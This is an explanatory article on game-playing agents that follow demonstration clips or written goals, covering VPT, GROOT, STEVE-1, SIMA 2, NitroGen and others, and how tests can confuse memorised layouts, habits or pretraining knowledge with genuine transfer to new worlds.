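# How game agents follow demonstrations recorded in a different world

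## Goals given by demonstration, and what can differ between the demonstration and the game

A reference-conditioned agent is a program that plays a video game and takes its goal from a recording, called the reference. The reference is a clip of a player doing something or, in some cases, a single image. The agent then has to do the same thing in its own game environment, called the play world. The idea comes from imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from examples of behaviour.

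The demonstration need not come from the world the agent plays in. For example, an agent standing in a savanna may be given a clip, a few seconds long, of a player chopping down a tree in a forest. The savanna has a different kind of tree, and the nearest one is behind the agent. If the agent ends up with wood, it may have picked up the goal from the clip, or it may chop every tree it comes across regardless of the clip. Having the wood is not enough to tell which.

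### Minecraft

Much of the research on agents that follow demonstrations uses Minecraft, a game in which players move through a landscape of cubic blocks that they can break, collect and build with. The game sets no compulsory goal, so it suits research in which a demonstration supplies the goal.

Minecraft generates a different world from each seed, a short number or piece of text that can be reused to recreate the same world. (In many other games, a seed generates a level, which is one particular layout of the game.) Each world is divided into biomes, which are types of region such as forest, plains or savanna, each with its own terrain, plants and animals. Savanna trees are acacias, which Minecraft's official site describes as about eight blocks tall, with diagonal trunks and flat canopies. So the tree in the running example changes in shape as well as location, and a player working up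 a slanted trunk has to aim differently than on a straight one.

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) gave its agents nearly the same controls that people have. The agent receives the screen image, shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, and chooses which keys to press and how to move the mouse twenty times a second. Even when it already faces a tree, the agent must hold the attack button for 60 consecutive actions, or three seconds, to get one log. The same button also hits animals and harvests crops, so a record of a player's button presses is a poor guide to the player's goal.

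### The policy, and what a clip adds to a sentence

The rule by which an agent picks its actions is its policy. For a reference-conditioned agent the notation is

π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, g)

which stands for the probability of action a at moment t, given everything the agent has observed up to that moment and given g. The observations o are screen images. The letter g is the goal embedding, a list of numbers into which a separate network, the encoder, compresses the reference. The encoder can use the whole clip, including its end. The policy can look only backwards, since the rest of its own game has not happened yet. In the running example g comes from the forest and every o comes from the savanna. Some general-purpose models take the frames of a video directly and have no separate encoder; for them g is shorthand for whatever they extract from the clip.

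*GROOT* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a Minecraft agent that takes its goal from a video instead of a typed instruction such as "chop a tree". The paper justifies this choice partly by how much a video can express. A picture of a finished house doesn't show how the builder put it up, whereas a video shows the steps in order. Language could in principle describe the steps too, but training an agent on written goals takes a huge number of recordings, each with a text that describes the play in full detail. Recordings without such texts are already plentiful.

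Goals given by demonstration are ambiguous, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. The sentence "chop a tree" leaves out the surroundings, but a clip also shows the forest, the time of day, the tool in the player's hand and the route to the trunk. The same clip fits a player who wanted any wood, oak wood in particular, or a clear path. An encoder could even take the goal to be holding the attack button for three seconds. Cai and colleagues therefore want a goal embedding that covers many tasks but leaves out needless information about the scene, and meeting either aim makes the other harder.

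Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, point out that a written goal such as gathering a resource carries over unchanged from one game to another, but the agent must still recognise the resource and find the right controls. A clip can help with both, provided it shows a game similar to the one the agent is playing.

### Behaviour cloning

The usual way to train these policies is behaviour cloning. It starts from recordings of people at play that contain both the screen images and the actions. For each moment the training procedure feeds the network what the player had seen so far, and adjusts the network so that the action the player actually took becomes more probable. Formally, it minimises

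−Σₜ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, g)

over all the recordings. If the player pressed attack and the network had given attack a probability of 0.9, that moment adds about 0.1 to the sum. If the network had given it 0.1, the moment adds 2.3. Nothing in the formula registers whether the tree fell.

Cai and colleagues illustrate the purpose of g with an agent that stands in grassland, holding an axe and facing a tree. In the recordings, some players chop the tree, while others go round it to explore. Without g, a clone can do no better than match the proportions in the recordings, so if seven players in ten chopped, it should chop about seven times in ten. If g separates the choppers from the explorers, the network can predict what both groups do, which lowers the sum.

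If nearly every player who holds an axe and faces a tree chops it, the screen alone predicts the action. The goal embedding then adds almost nothing, and behaviour cloning barely trains the network to use it. The network can fit its data very well and still make little use of the reference, at least for the most common actions. Chopping trees is one of these, because players need wood to get most of Minecraft's other tools and materials.

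### VPT: getting actions out of ordinary video

Behaviour cloning needs a record of the player's actions, which the millions of gameplay videos on the internet do not contain. A viewer can see a tree come down but not which keys the player pressed. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI released VPT in 2022 to get round this problem.

The team first hired contractors through a freelancing platform, at $20 an hour, to play a modified copy of Minecraft that recorded the video and every keypress and mouse movement. At first, the team told them only to play the game's survival mode as they normally would. Later it asked them to collect as much wood as possible, build a basic house in ten minutes, or make a diamond pickaxe within twenty.

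From 1,962 hours of these recordings, general play plus the wood-collecting task, the team trained an inverse dynamics model. This is a network that watches a stretch of video and works out which action the player took at each frame:

p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, …, o_T)

where T is the last frame of the stretch. The difference from a policy lies in the frames after t. If the view swings left in the next few frames, the player moved the mouse left, and the network need not work out why. A policy that sees only the past has to guess what the player is about to do, which depends on what the player wants. The inverse dynamics model therefore has the easier job and needs far less data. It takes 128 frames at a time, and Baker and colleagues kept only its answers for the middle 64, so that nearly every label rests on at least a second and a half of footage on either side.

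The team then collected about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video from the web and filtered out other game modes and footage with logos or a streamer's face, which left about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model labelled this video with actions, and the team trained the VPT foundation model on the labelled video by behaviour cloning.

The VPT model's policy, π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ), has no goal input g, so nobody can tell it what to do. It still chops trees because the people in its training videos do. For researchers studying reference-conditioned agents, VPT shows how much an agent can do in Minecraft without a goal. It also provides materials they can use. OpenAI released the contractor recordings and the model, and GROOT builds on VPT's network design and can use its inverse dynamics model to label videos.

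### Three ways in which a test can depart from training

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes tests in new environments by comparing the contexts used in training with those used in testing. A context is whatever determines a particular environment, such as its seed. The agents in the survey have no reference clip to follow. When an agent does have one, a test can differ from training in the world where the agent plays, in the world where the clip was recorded, or in how the two are paired.

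In a world shift, the play world differs from the worlds in the training data. The running example is a world shift if the agent's training data included no savanna. Luo and colleagues distinguish a new map, which usually keeps a game's rules and controls, from a new mode, which can change the rewards, opponents or rules, and from an entirely new game. A new Minecraft seed in a familiar biome is about the mildest world shift, and an unfamiliar biome is a somewhat larger one. However, a really unfamiliar biome is hard to find for an agent trained on 70,000 hours of web video, which almost certainly includes savannas.

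In a reference shift, the clip comes from a different distribution than the references used in training. Suppose that all the training clips were clean, first-person recordings, and that the forest clip has a streamer's face in one corner or shows the player from behind. The agent may handle forests and savannas equally well, but it was never trained on a reference that looks like this one. Filters like the one Baker and colleagues applied make training easier, but they also remove untidy clips, so an agent trained on the filtered videos has no experience with such clips when somebody gives it one as a reference.

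A less obvious case is a pairing shift, in which the reference and the play world are each familiar but training never combined them. For example, the agent may have seen many forest clips and played in many savannas, but every forest clip came with play in a forest. This happens in self-imitation training, the method behind GROOT, where one recording serves as both the reference and the behaviour to reproduce, so the clip and the play share a biome. Under such training, the running example is a pairing shift no matter how many savannas the data contain.

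Kirk and colleagues describe a near equivalent, combinatorial interpolation, in which each factor takes a value that occurred in training but the combination is new. They warn that if two factors always vary together in training, the agent cannot learn that they can vary independently. The warning applies to self-imitation, because nothing in the agent's training data shows that the clip can be set in a forest while the game is set in a savanna.

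The shifts can also occur together. If an agent watches a clip from a different game, in an unfamiliar graphics style, and then plays in an unfamiliar biome, all of them are present, and a failure is hard to trace to any one of them.

### Four things that go by the name of memorisation

There are at least four ways an agent can succeed without taking the goal from the reference. People tend to call all of them memorisation, but a test that exposes one can miss the others.

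The simplest case is a remembered layout. An agent that trains repeatedly on one seed can learn that there is a tree eleven blocks ahead and to the left, and go there without needing to recognise a tree. That memory doesn't help it in the savanna on a new seed. Kirk and colleagues note that policies often fail on random seeds they did not train on, as one would expect if they had memorised their levels. For this reason, the standard procedure in Procgen, a set of small arcade-style games with generated levels, is to train on 200 fixed levels and test on the full range.

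A habit triggered by the scene is more robust. The agent chops a tree whenever it sees one, whatever the clip showed. In the notation, π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, g) is the same for every g, so the agent is a VPT with an encoder that has no effect on its actions. Such an agent can handle new seeds, and it can handle the savanna too if it recognizes acacias as trees. To someone who tests it with only the forest clip, it appears to follow instructions perfectly.

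Copying the reference's actions is the opposite fault. The agent relies too much on g and too little on its own screen. If the player in the forest took four steps forward and held the attack button, the agent does the same, even if it ends up attacking the air. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this mechanical imitation in *GROOT-2*, the successor to GROOT. In their example, the clip shows a player walking forward underground and mining a diamond, and an agent that repeats the walk in another cave ends up in lava. Copying does work when the play world matches the recording. *ICLWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from demonstrations, notes more generally that an agent can succeed in the demonstrated situation through repetition, without having learned the rule.

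An agent can also act on knowledge from pretraining. Luo and colleagues contrast VPT, whose pretraining supplies motor behaviour, with JARVIS-VLA, a Minecraft agent built on a model that already had general knowledge of images and language. A model like that may well have learned from beginner's guides to Minecraft. It could recognise the game from two frames of the clip, notice that its own inventory is empty, and go for wood because that is how a game of Minecraft starts. Unlike a habit, this is knowledge the agent can reason with, and using it is hard to call a defect, since an experienced human player would do the same. But it makes success in a famous game weak evidence that the agent learned anything from the clip beyond which game it was playing.

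Transfer means that the agent succeeds in a new play world and that its success depends on the goal shown in the reference clip. In the savanna, the agent would turn round, because the trees are behind it, walk to an acacia by whatever route the ground allows, and hold the attack button on the slanted trunk until it had its logs. Few of these movements need to appear in the clip. If the same agent started in the same spot with a clip of a player hunting a cow, it would leave the acacia alone and look for an animal. An agent that only copies movements fails the first condition, and an agent that chops by habit, or because wood usually comes first, fails the second. *V-ICAL Bench* (2026), which tests general-purpose models on games after they have watched a video, describes the task similarly, as inferring a workable strategy from the demonstration and then carrying it out through continuous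 interaction with the game.

An agent can transfer a goal from a clip even though some of its habits, such as how it handles an axe, may come from other people's videos, as long as the clip determines whether it uses the axe on a tree. It is harder to say how closely the goal has to match. If the clip shows an oak and the savanna has only acacias, an agent that brings back acacia logs has succeeded at "get wood" and failed at "get oak". The clip doesn't show which goal the player meant, so whoever runs the test has to decide beforehand what counts as success.

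## New biomes and new games when the goal is given in words

An agent told in words to "hunt a pig" has no recording to interpret, whereas a recorded hunt might show a forest while the agent plays in a savanna. Moving an agent with a written goal to a new biome or game changes only the world it plays in, so these experiments show how much that change alone lowers performance.

How much an agent's performance drops depends partly on what the developers kept out of training. Luo and colleagues distinguish between a new map, a new mode and a new game. These are usually in order from the smallest change to the largest, but not always. They cite experiments on Atari games in which agents failed after the tester switched the same game to another mode. An agent may also do well in a new game without having worked out any unfamiliar rules, because it already knows how to walk around and pick things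 up.

Methods also differ in what they carry over to a new game. DreamerV3, a learning program that handles more than 150 tasks, keeps the same method and settings but trains a new agent for each task, so its results are not evidence about whether an agent trained on one game can play another. Most agents in this line of research keep their trained network instead. Researchers call it zero-shot transfer if these agents play the new game without further training, and fine-tuning if they first train on recordings of it. A good score after fine-tuning is weaker evidence of transfer because the agent has practised the new game.

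### From Plains to Flat

An early test in Minecraft changed only the biome. In *Open-World Multi-Task Control Through Goal-Aware Representation Learning* (2023), Cai, Wang and colleagues, several of whom went on to build GROOT, trained an agent that converts a goal given in words into a goal embedding. To get recordings, they ran VPT, which cannot take a goal, and kept the stretches of play in which it happened to complete one of their tasks, labeling each stretch with the task completed.

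For the biome test, the agent learned only from play in Plains, where the tasks were to collect oak wood and to hunt sheep, cows and pigs. The team then put it in Flat, a level landscape, and asked it to hunt the same three animals. Flat also contained wolves, mushroom cows and other creatures not found in Plains. On average, the agent killed the target animal in 58% of runs. Cai and colleagues describe this as comparable to the success rate of an agent trained on Flat.

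An agent could get a decent success rate by attacking everything within reach, so the team also measured precision, which is the number of times the agent achieved the requested goal divided by the total number of goals it achieved. Precision in Flat averaged 83%, with 70% for one animal and 89% for each of the other two. An agent that attacked sheep, cows and pigs indiscriminately would score about a third if all three were equally common, so the words clearly influenced which animals the tested agent attacked.

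When Cai and colleagues removed the goal from the agent's input in a further experiment in Plains, average success fell from 55% to 25%. Precision was 26%, about what one would expect from an agent that ignored the goal when there are four tasks. The agent still collected wood in 44% of runs but killed a pig in only 11%, probably because trees are more common than animals. This is the tree-chopping habit from the running example, and a tester who asked only for wood would have missed it.

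Scenery can also reveal the goal. The same team trained agents on two tasks, collecting logs and hunting sheep. In one version, both tasks took place in ordinary plains. In the other, every sheep hunt started in snowy plains, which look different but are about as easy to cross. The agents did much better in the version with snow, because snow always meant that the task was hunting sheep. An agent that learns this way barely needs the words, and it might well hunt sheep if asked for logs in the snow. The Flat test avoids this problem because all the training goals came with the same Plains scenery.

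The result covers only one pair of biomes. Flat has few obstacles, and a pig looks the same there as in Plains, so the agent never had to recognise a target whose shape had changed, as it would with the acacia. The team also had tasks in Forest, where trees block the view, but reports no test of the Plains agent there.

### SIMA 2 in ASKA and Minecraft

Google DeepMind's SIMA agents face a bigger change, the move to a different game. SIMA 1, from 2024, followed short instructions such as "Go to the campfire" in a range of 3D games. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes its successor, which is built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. The team tuned a small version of Gemini on recordings of people playing seven commercial games and three research environments, then trained it further by trial and error in those worlds. Like SIMA 1, SIMA 2 sees the screen and operates a keyboard and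 mouse, but it can also reason in words before it acts.

The team then measured success rates in two games that it had left out of this training, ASKA and Minecraft. ASKA is a survival game in which the player builds a Viking village. For Minecraft, the team used 50 combat, gathering and crafting tasks from MineDojo, a public collection of Minecraft tasks, and tested each in 15 starting configurations. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by over 10% in both games. In ASKA, SIMA 1 could do little more than open the map or pick up an object right beside it. In Minecraft, SIMA 1 completed only two of the 50 kinds of task, harvesting dirt and fighting spiders, while SIMA 2 had some success in 26. A task apparently counted toward the 26 even if SIMA 2 succeeded in only one of the 15 configurations.

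SIMA 1 had learned about campfires in other games, but when given the campfire instruction in ASKA, it struggled to apply the idea to the new graphics. SIMA 2 looked around, noticed something in the distance that might be a campfire, and went to check. Gemini's broader experience of images probably helped, but SIMA 2's training data and methods also differed, so the comparison doesn't show that Gemini alone caused the improvement.

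The SIMA Team also recruited people who played video games but had never played ASKA or Minecraft. The team gave them written instructions on the controls and basic mechanics, and counted only their first attempts, because people stop being novices after two or three tasks. They completed about 32% of a sample of 25 ASKA tasks and 19% of 16 Minecraft tasks. The team suggests that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a person new to the game, but warns against reading too much into the comparison. People more often ran out of time, while the agents tended to fail because they explored badly. With a longer time limit, the novices might have completed considerably more tasks.

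SIMA 2 attempted another set of ASKA tasks, including gathering berries, sleeping in a shelter and opening the workshop menu. A Gemini model watched each attempt and rated it from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. At first SIMA 2 succeeded at less than a quarter of the tasks. It then trained on its own rated attempts and eventually scored above 50 on every task. Only the initial result is evidence about transfer to a new game, because the later scores came after training in ASKA.

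### Unseen games without practice

*Game-TARS* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) trained an agent on more than 500 games and tested it on games outside that collection. New games often have new controls, and a model that has mostly seen players jump with the space bar may press space even when its instructions name another key. ByteDance randomly swapped keys in some training recordings and stated the new assignments in the prompt, so the model had to read them.

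Four of the unseen games were free browser games from the website Poki: a race, a jumping game, a flying game and Temple Run, in which the player runs along an endless obstacle course. Game-TARS received the basic rules and controls in writing. It outscored human beginners in the jumping and flying games. However, ByteDance compared the agent's best score from at least five runs with the best score among at least four people, so the result doesn't show how often the agent plays that well. The games also paused while the model computed its next move, which helps when reaction time matters.

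When ByteDance added training data from other games, Game-TARS's success rate in Minecraft rose from 42% to 65%. This is evidence that skills carry over between games, but it doesn't show how the agent performs in an unseen game, because Game-TARS also trained on Minecraft.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Game Generation to Game Playing*, collected demonstrations without human players. In their system, a coding model writes small games for the platform Roblox, along with a scripted player for each. The scripted player can read the game's internal state, including the location of every target, but it must act through keyboard and mouse. The agent, SCRIPT2PLAY, learns from recordings of the successful runs and receives only the screen and a written instruction. The training data totals 150.3 hours, with 123.4 from 41 generated Roblox games and the rest from Minecraft.

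The coding model also creates pairs of tasks with identical scenes and different goals, such as shooting all the red targets or all the blue ones. If a scripted player that shoots blue targets is often scored as completing the red task, the system discards the game. This forces the agent to learn from the instruction, since the scene doesn't reveal the goal. Testers can check a finished agent in a similar way with a wrong-goal control, a run that gives the agent a different goal but keeps everything else the same.

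SCRIPT2PLAY then played five games from OmniGameArena, a benchmark built in a game engine that its gameplay training didn't include. It averaged 0.640 out of 1, compared with 0.473 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best general-purpose model tested. Stronger models have appeared since. In ViZDoom, a research version of the 1993 shooter Doom, SCRIPT2PLAY averaged a reward of 12.92, compared with 14.54 for Game-TARS and 11.32 for GPT-5. It did worst on a map where the player also has to look for health and ammunition. The instruction mentioned only killing enemies, and an agent that sees one frame at a time can't keep track of where it has searched.

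Liu and colleagues also trained smaller versions on selected kinds of generated games to see which skills transferred. The table shows how these versions scored in three OmniGameArena games.

| Training games | Monster Shoot | Obstacle Run 3D | Last Stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat and shooting | 0.722 | 0.066 | 0.108 |
| Running and jumping | 0.000 | 0.215 | 0.139 |
| Dodging and survival | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.744 |
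| No training, random actions | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.088 |

An agent without the relevant skill scored about as badly as one that pressed keys at random. So SCRIPT2PLAY can apply a skill to a game it has never seen, with different graphics and physics, but there is little sign that it can develop a missing skill from the instruction. Adding running and jumping games to the dodging games even lowered the score in Last Stand from 0.744 to 0.427, because the agent kept moving forward out of habit and fell off sooner.

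### What NitroGen's 52% compares

*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) reports an improvement of up to 52% on games the agent had never played. This figure is not the agent's success rate in those games.

NitroGen takes a single frame and produces the next gamepad movements, without being given a goal in words or otherwise. The team trained it on 40,000 hours of gameplay video from more than 1,000 games. The players in these videos displayed their button presses on screen, so the team could read the actions off the video. To test transfer, the team trained NitroGen on all the games but one, then fine-tuned it on recordings of the omitted game. They compared it with an agent of the same design, trained from scratch on the same recordings with the same amount of computing.

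The 52% is a relative gain on combat tasks in a 3D action role-playing game, after fine-tuning on 30 hours of play. If the agent that started from scratch completed 40% of the tasks, for example, the pretrained one would complete about 61%. The figure measures how much experience with other games helps an agent that then trains on the new one.

The gain was smaller for navigation (25%) and for tasks specific to that game (5%). Magne and colleagues also tried a roguelike, a dungeon game that generates new levels for each run. The gain there averaged 10% across different amounts of training data, compared with 25% for the role-playing game. They attribute the difference to the training videos, which contain fewer games that look and play like the roguelike.

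Liu and colleagues tested NitroGen without fine-tuning in their OmniGameArena comparison, where it averaged 0.064. In the three games for which they also give a score for random actions, NitroGen averaged 0.060 and random actions averaged 0.032. This was a hard test for an agent that can't read instructions, but it shows how much results can differ when the agent isn't fine-tuned.

NitroGen's results in games from its training set are also relevant to memorisation. Some of these games have fixed layouts, which the agent may have seen in the videos, while others generate new levels every time. Magne and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups. That is encouraging, but with only 15 attempts per game, they could have missed a moderate difference.

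A study summarised by Luo and colleagues helps explain why combat gained more than tasks specific to one game. It compared 120 combinations of model size, amount of training data and variety of game worlds. More variety improved performance in new worlds related to the training worlds, but helped little in distant ones. Early in training, the models mainly learned to use the interface, which was useful in almost every world. Later they learned more about particular worlds, which improved performance only in the training worlds and closely related ones.

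### How an unseen game can still be familiar

A game left out of the gameplay recordings can still appear in a model's pretraining data, and the web material that Gemini learned from is full of Minecraft. The SIMA Team acknowledges this and uses Minecraft partly to test how far SIMA 2 can rely on Gemini's knowledge of the game.

ASKA is a better test in this respect because it came out only in June 2024, in early access. Even so, guides and videos may have reached the web before Google finished training the underlying model. SIMA 2 also trained on Valheim, another Viking survival game. The result still has some value, but ASKA is less of a leap for SIMA 2 than "new game" suggests.

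In 2025, the SIMA Team tested two untuned Gemini models on automatically scored tasks from the ten training worlds. The models completed 3.2% and 7.0% of the tasks, so knowing about games was not enough to play them. SIMA 2's ability to control a character must therefore have come largely from its gameplay training, even if Gemini contributed knowledge.

This argument no longer works for the newest models. In Minecraft tests by Liu and colleagues, the general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon completed 82.7% of the tasks, while SCRIPT2PLAY completed 69.6% even though it had trained on Minecraft. These numbers are not directly comparable with the SIMA Team's because the tasks and set-up differ. Still, general-purpose models can evidently now handle the controls too. We can't tell from the score how much of the model's success comes from guides, recordings of play or a general ability to work things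 out.

A test game can also leak into training through the visual encoder, which some agents use to convert the screen image into numbers for the policy. Developers often train the encoder separately. If they tune it on screenshots from all their games, including the test game, it will be adapted to how that game looks even though the agent has never trained on demonstrations from it.

The designers' knowledge of the tests also shaped the training data. Liu and colleagues decided how much of each skill to include partly by surveying the tasks in public benchmarks. SCRIPT2PLAY was not trained on gameplay from OmniGameArena or ViZDoom, but its developers had a good idea of what such benchmarks require. Their agents did so badly without the matching skill that this choice of training data probably mattered a great deal.

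Testers can avoid some of these problems by using worlds that did not exist when the model was trained. SIMA 2 walked to requested objects in photorealistic scenes from Genie 3, a Google model that generates interactive worlds on demand. The scenes were new, but they contained familiar kinds of things, such as streets and trees.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract turn-based games, makes the rules unfamiliar as well. It gives no instructions, so the player has to discover how each game works and what the goal is. Models are scored on how efficiently they act compared with people. Luo and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the benchmark's standard software for connecting models to the games, and 98% with software that handles the model's reasoning and conversation history differently. So a current model that does well in a new game may have either recognised it or worked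 it out while playing.

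## GROOT: following videos recorded in another Minecraft biome

In 2023, Cai and colleagues gave their agent GROOT 30 Minecraft tasks, each with a video clip recorded in a different biome from the one it had to play in. People who compared videos preferred GROOT's play to that of earlier agents, but usually preferred a human player's to GROOT's. The effect of changing biomes is harder to determine, though the way the team trained GROOT gives some reason to expect that the change made it play worse.

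### From the clip to the goal embedding

GROOT's encoder first uses an image-recognition network to condense each frame of the clip into a list of 1,024 numbers. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then relates each frame to the frames before and after it.

The transformer also receives a condition slot, an extra input that starts out the same for every clip and collects information from all the frames. The encoder then uses the slot's final contents to compute a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the embedding. During training, GROOT draws the embedding at random from this distribution, and the noise makes it hard for the embedding to carry very fine detail. During play, GROOT uses the means as the embedding.

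The policy follows VPT's design, with a memory of the past 128 steps. Cai and colleagues added a cross-attention layer to each of its four blocks. These layers use data from the agent's own game to determine how much weight to give each condition slot. The team chose cross-attention so that the policy could compare its progress with the clip and then do whatever remains.

However, the standard version of GROOT has only one slot. Attention weights must add up to 1, so that slot gets a weight of 1 whatever is on the screen. Each layer therefore adds the same information from the clip at every step, and the rest of the network has to compute how much of the task is left.

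The policy also receives its own previous action, which the team found made its behaviour smoother and sped up training. This may make the clip less important at some moments, because if the agent has just been holding the attack button, the policy can predict that it should keep holding it without using the clip.

### The training objective

The objective starts from a different problem, predicting the rest of a video from its beginning. What comes next depends on how the game works and on what the player wants. The game works the same way for everyone, so a network that predicts well must somehow represent the player's goal. Cai and colleagues write this with a standard inequality:

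log p(future | past) ≥ E[log p(future | past, g)] − KL(q(g | whole clip) ‖ p(g | past))

The left side measures how well the network predicts the later frames. The right side can never exceed the left, so raising it also raises the minimum for the left. E is an average over embeddings g drawn from q, the encoder's distribution. The other distribution, p(g | past), comes from a second network called the prior, which predicts the embedding from the beginning of the clip. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero when the two are identical.

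The first term on the right still asks for future frames. Each new frame results from the player's action and the game's response to it. Training can't change how the game responds, so the team treats that part as a constant and drops it, which leaves only the probability of the actions. Written as a loss to minimise, the objective becomes

−Σₜ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, g) + λ Σₜ KL(q(g | o₁, …, o_T) ‖ p(g | o₁, …, oₜ))

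The first sum is the ordinary behaviour cloning loss. The second is the KL penalty, weighted by λ = 0.01, which limits how much information the embedding can carry. In the team's later implementation, according to CraftJarvis' *Built-in Models*, the prior takes only the first frame as input.

Suppose the prior gives one number in the embedding a mean of 0, the encoder gives it a mean of 2, and both distributions have a standard deviation of 1. The divergence is 2²/2 = 2, which adds a penalty of 0.02 per step after weighting. If this number lets the policy give the player's next action a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the first sum falls by 0.59 at that step, far more than the penalty adds. A number that recorded where a distant sheep went later in the clip would add the same penalty without reducing the first sum, so training should remove that information from the embedding.

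The penalty does much less to keep scenery out of the embedding. The prior is conditioned on the start of the clip, which already shows that the player is in a forest. If the encoder puts the forest into the embedding too, its distribution can still match the prior's, and the penalty stays at zero. Behaviour cloning does not particularly encourage the encoder to include the forest either, because the policy's own observations already show it. The objective therefore has little or no effect on whether the embedding contains the biome, which an agent should ignore when the clip comes from somewhere else.

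### One recording in two roles

Cai and colleagues trained GROOT from scratch on about 2,000 hours of recordings that OpenAI's contractors had made for VPT. They cut the recordings into segments of 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. In this self-imitation training, each segment was both the reference and the behaviour to reproduce, so the team needed no labels and could use any recording.

A reference video from another biome is therefore a pairing shift for GROOT, because the embedding may indicate one biome while the screen shows another. The timing also differs from training, where the reference and the play begin and end together. In the SkillForge test, the agent played for 600 frames, almost five times the length of its clip, and had to keep going long after any training segment would have ended.

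GROOT might still be able to follow a video from another biome, because a single embedding has to help predict 128 actions. The player's activity is useful for nearly all of them, whereas the position of one tree helps with only a few. But the embedding can also encode the player's movements, which leads to mechanical imitation. Too strong a KL penalty can instead cause posterior collapse, in which the embedding stops influencing the actions. GROOT's successor, GROOT-2, addresses both problems.

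### STEVE-1 and its 16-frame clips

GROOT's main competitor in the test was STEVE-1, an agent that takes its goal from a much shorter clip of 16 frames, less than a second of play. In *STEVE-1*, Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) trained the existing VPT model further to follow goals, with only $60 of additional computing. An existing network called MineCLIP converts the frames into an embedding. MineCLIP was trained on Minecraft videos and their transcripts to give similar embeddings to clips and texts with similar meanings.

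To train STEVE-1, Lifshitz and colleagues picked moments at random intervals in each recording. The 16 frames ending at each moment became the goal for the play leading up to it. If the player had cut down a tree by that moment, the agent had to learn the actions that came before. Each goal was an outcome the player had reached in the same world, so in training STEVE-1, like GROOT, never had to pair a goal from one biome with play in another.

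Even with a goal, STEVE-1 often fell back on what VPT would have done anyway. To counter this, Lifshitz and colleagues ran the network both with and without the goal at every step and exaggerated the difference:

scores = (1 + λ) × scores with the goal − λ × scores without it

The scores determine the probability of each action. This λ is unrelated to the one in GROOT's loss. STEVE-1 did best with λ between about 5 and 7, when it collected 15 times as much wood as with λ at 0. So the network had learned the connection between the goal and the actions, but with λ at 0 its habitual behavior outweighed the goal's influence.

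A very short clip can show a result without showing how to get there. Cai and colleagues gave GROOT and STEVE-1 a reference video for digging down and, once the agents had reached the right depth, another for mining horizontally in search of diamonds. GROOT kept its depth for long stretches and found diamonds in 4 of 25 runs (16%). STEVE-1 soon sank to the unbreakable rock at the bottom of the world, got stuck there, and found none. A difference of four runs is small, but STEVE-1 also had trouble holding its depth with several different clips.

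Clips also include details irrelevant to the goal. One of STEVE-1's reference clips showed a player building a tower out of logs. With enough training, the agent sometimes collected logs first and then built a small tower, although it could have used dirt. Lifshitz and colleagues think it probably did this because the tower in the clip was made of logs.

### The SkillForge test

To test GROOT, Cai and colleagues created Minecraft SkillForge, a set of 30 tasks divided equally among collecting, exploring, crafting, using tools, surviving and building. Some are simple, such as chopping down trees, while others need several steps in the right order, such as digging three blocks down and covering the hole from inside, or stacking two snow blocks and a carved pumpkin to make a snow golem.

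Three people each recorded two videos of every task. From these six, the team chose the video that best matched the task description and gave GROOT the first 128 frames. For the version of STEVE-1 that takes visual goals, they picked the 16 frames that best conveyed the task from all six videos. The videos came from a different biome than the test, though the team doesn't name the biome for each task.

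The agents then produced ten 30-second videos for each task, and three experienced players attempted the tasks under the same conditions. Student judges with a few hours to several years of Minecraft experience compared pairs of videos and chose the one that fitted the task better. They followed a ranking of behaviors for each task. For wood, running away ranked lowest, approaching trees ranked higher, and chopping them and collecting the logs ranked highest. The judges made 1,500 comparisons in all.

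Cai and colleagues turned these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Their conference slides list the ratings, with VPT fixed at 1500 as the reference point. The right-hand column below shows how often GROOT's video would beat one from each rival, according to the Elo formula.

| Player | Elo rating | Predicted share of wins for GROOT |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced people | 2034 | 24% |
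| GROOT | 1829 | – |
| STEVE-1 | 1679 | 70% |
| VPT | 1500 | 87% |

The formula for the probability that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R is a player's rating. GROOT is 150 points ahead of STEVE-1, so the exponent is −150/400 = −0.375. Ten to the power of −0.375 is about 0.42, and 1/1.42 is 0.70.

After each comparison, the winner's rating rises by 8 points multiplied by the probability that it would have lost, and the loser's rating falls by the same amount. With a gap of 150 points, GROOT gains 2.4 points when it beats STEVE-1 and loses 5.6 when STEVE-1 wins. If GROOT wins 70% of the time, these changes cancel out on average and the ratings settle at this gap. If it won more often, the gap would keep growing.

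A 70% win rate doesn't directly measure how often GROOT completes a task, because GROOT could win by getting a little further when both agents fail. The team therefore also measured success rates on nine of the tasks. On six of them, including shooting a bow, sleeping in a bed and cooking food in a furnace, GROOT came close to the 100% that people achieved. It built a snow golem in 60% of runs and made obsidian, by combining water and lava, in 50%. Its usual mistake in those two tasks was picking the wrong item from the row of icons at the bottom of the screen.

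STEVE-1 did better than GROOT only in crafting tasks. GROOT's biggest advantage was in building and tool use, where the player's method matters more. Building tasks are also rare in the training recordings, and some may be absent. Only GROOT ever succeeded in covering the hole or building the golem, which would be difficult to do by habit.

### How much the clip contributed

Most of the tasks begin with a strong hint, so an agent could do quite well by ignoring the clip and using whatever it was holding. In the bow task, the agent starts out holding a bow, with arrows in its inventory. In the sleeping task it holds a bed, and in the task of leading animals it holds a stack of leads, with five sheep and five cows nearby.

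The tasks are varied enough that an agent with one fixed habit can't do well across all of them. A version of VPT that OpenAI had trained to find diamonds looks for trees first wherever it starts. This habit would help in the wood task, but the agent ranked last overall.

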